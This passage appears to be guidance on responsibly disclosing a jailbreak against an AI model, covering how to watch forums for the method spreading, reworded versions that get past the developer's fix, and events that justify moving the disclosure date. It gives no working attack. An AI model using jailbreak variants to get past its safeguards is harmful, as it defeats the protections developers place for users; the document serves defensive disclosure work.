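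A search for the paper's title will miss posts by members who rename the method, translate it or learn of it from the news. The researcher should also search for the method's distinctive idea, unusual wording, and complaints about the new filter. Asking about the jailbreak on a forum is a bad way to learn whether members know of it, because the question gives a hint to those who don't.

A link to the paper is less serious than a reworded version that gets past the fix, a paid service that includes the method, or posts in which several people report successful tests. The developer can check whether unrelated accounts are trying the method. If a reworded version works, the researcher should report it privately as a new weakness and hold back any details that aren't already public.

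Before the agreed date, some events should bring publication forward:

- **A working copy appears on a forum.** The one-week deadline for weaknesses already in criminal hands then applies.
- **The developer sees unrelated accounts using the method.** This is stronger evidence than a forum post, because it shows use.
- **Someone else reports the same weakness.** One duplicate is a reason to review the date, and several in a short time are a reason to shorten it.
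- **Details leak, or a journalist asks about them.** The prepared warning should go out as soon as the leak gives criminals enough to start searching.
- **The fix is ready early and passes repeated tests.** Waiting longer then gains little, unless other developers are still exposed.

An unsupported boast or a new paper on the same broad family of jailbreaks isn't enough reason to move the disclosure date. When the date does move, the warning and any temporary protection should come first. The full method can stay private until the fix works, even if part of the method has leaked, because many people who saw the rumour still won't have a working version.
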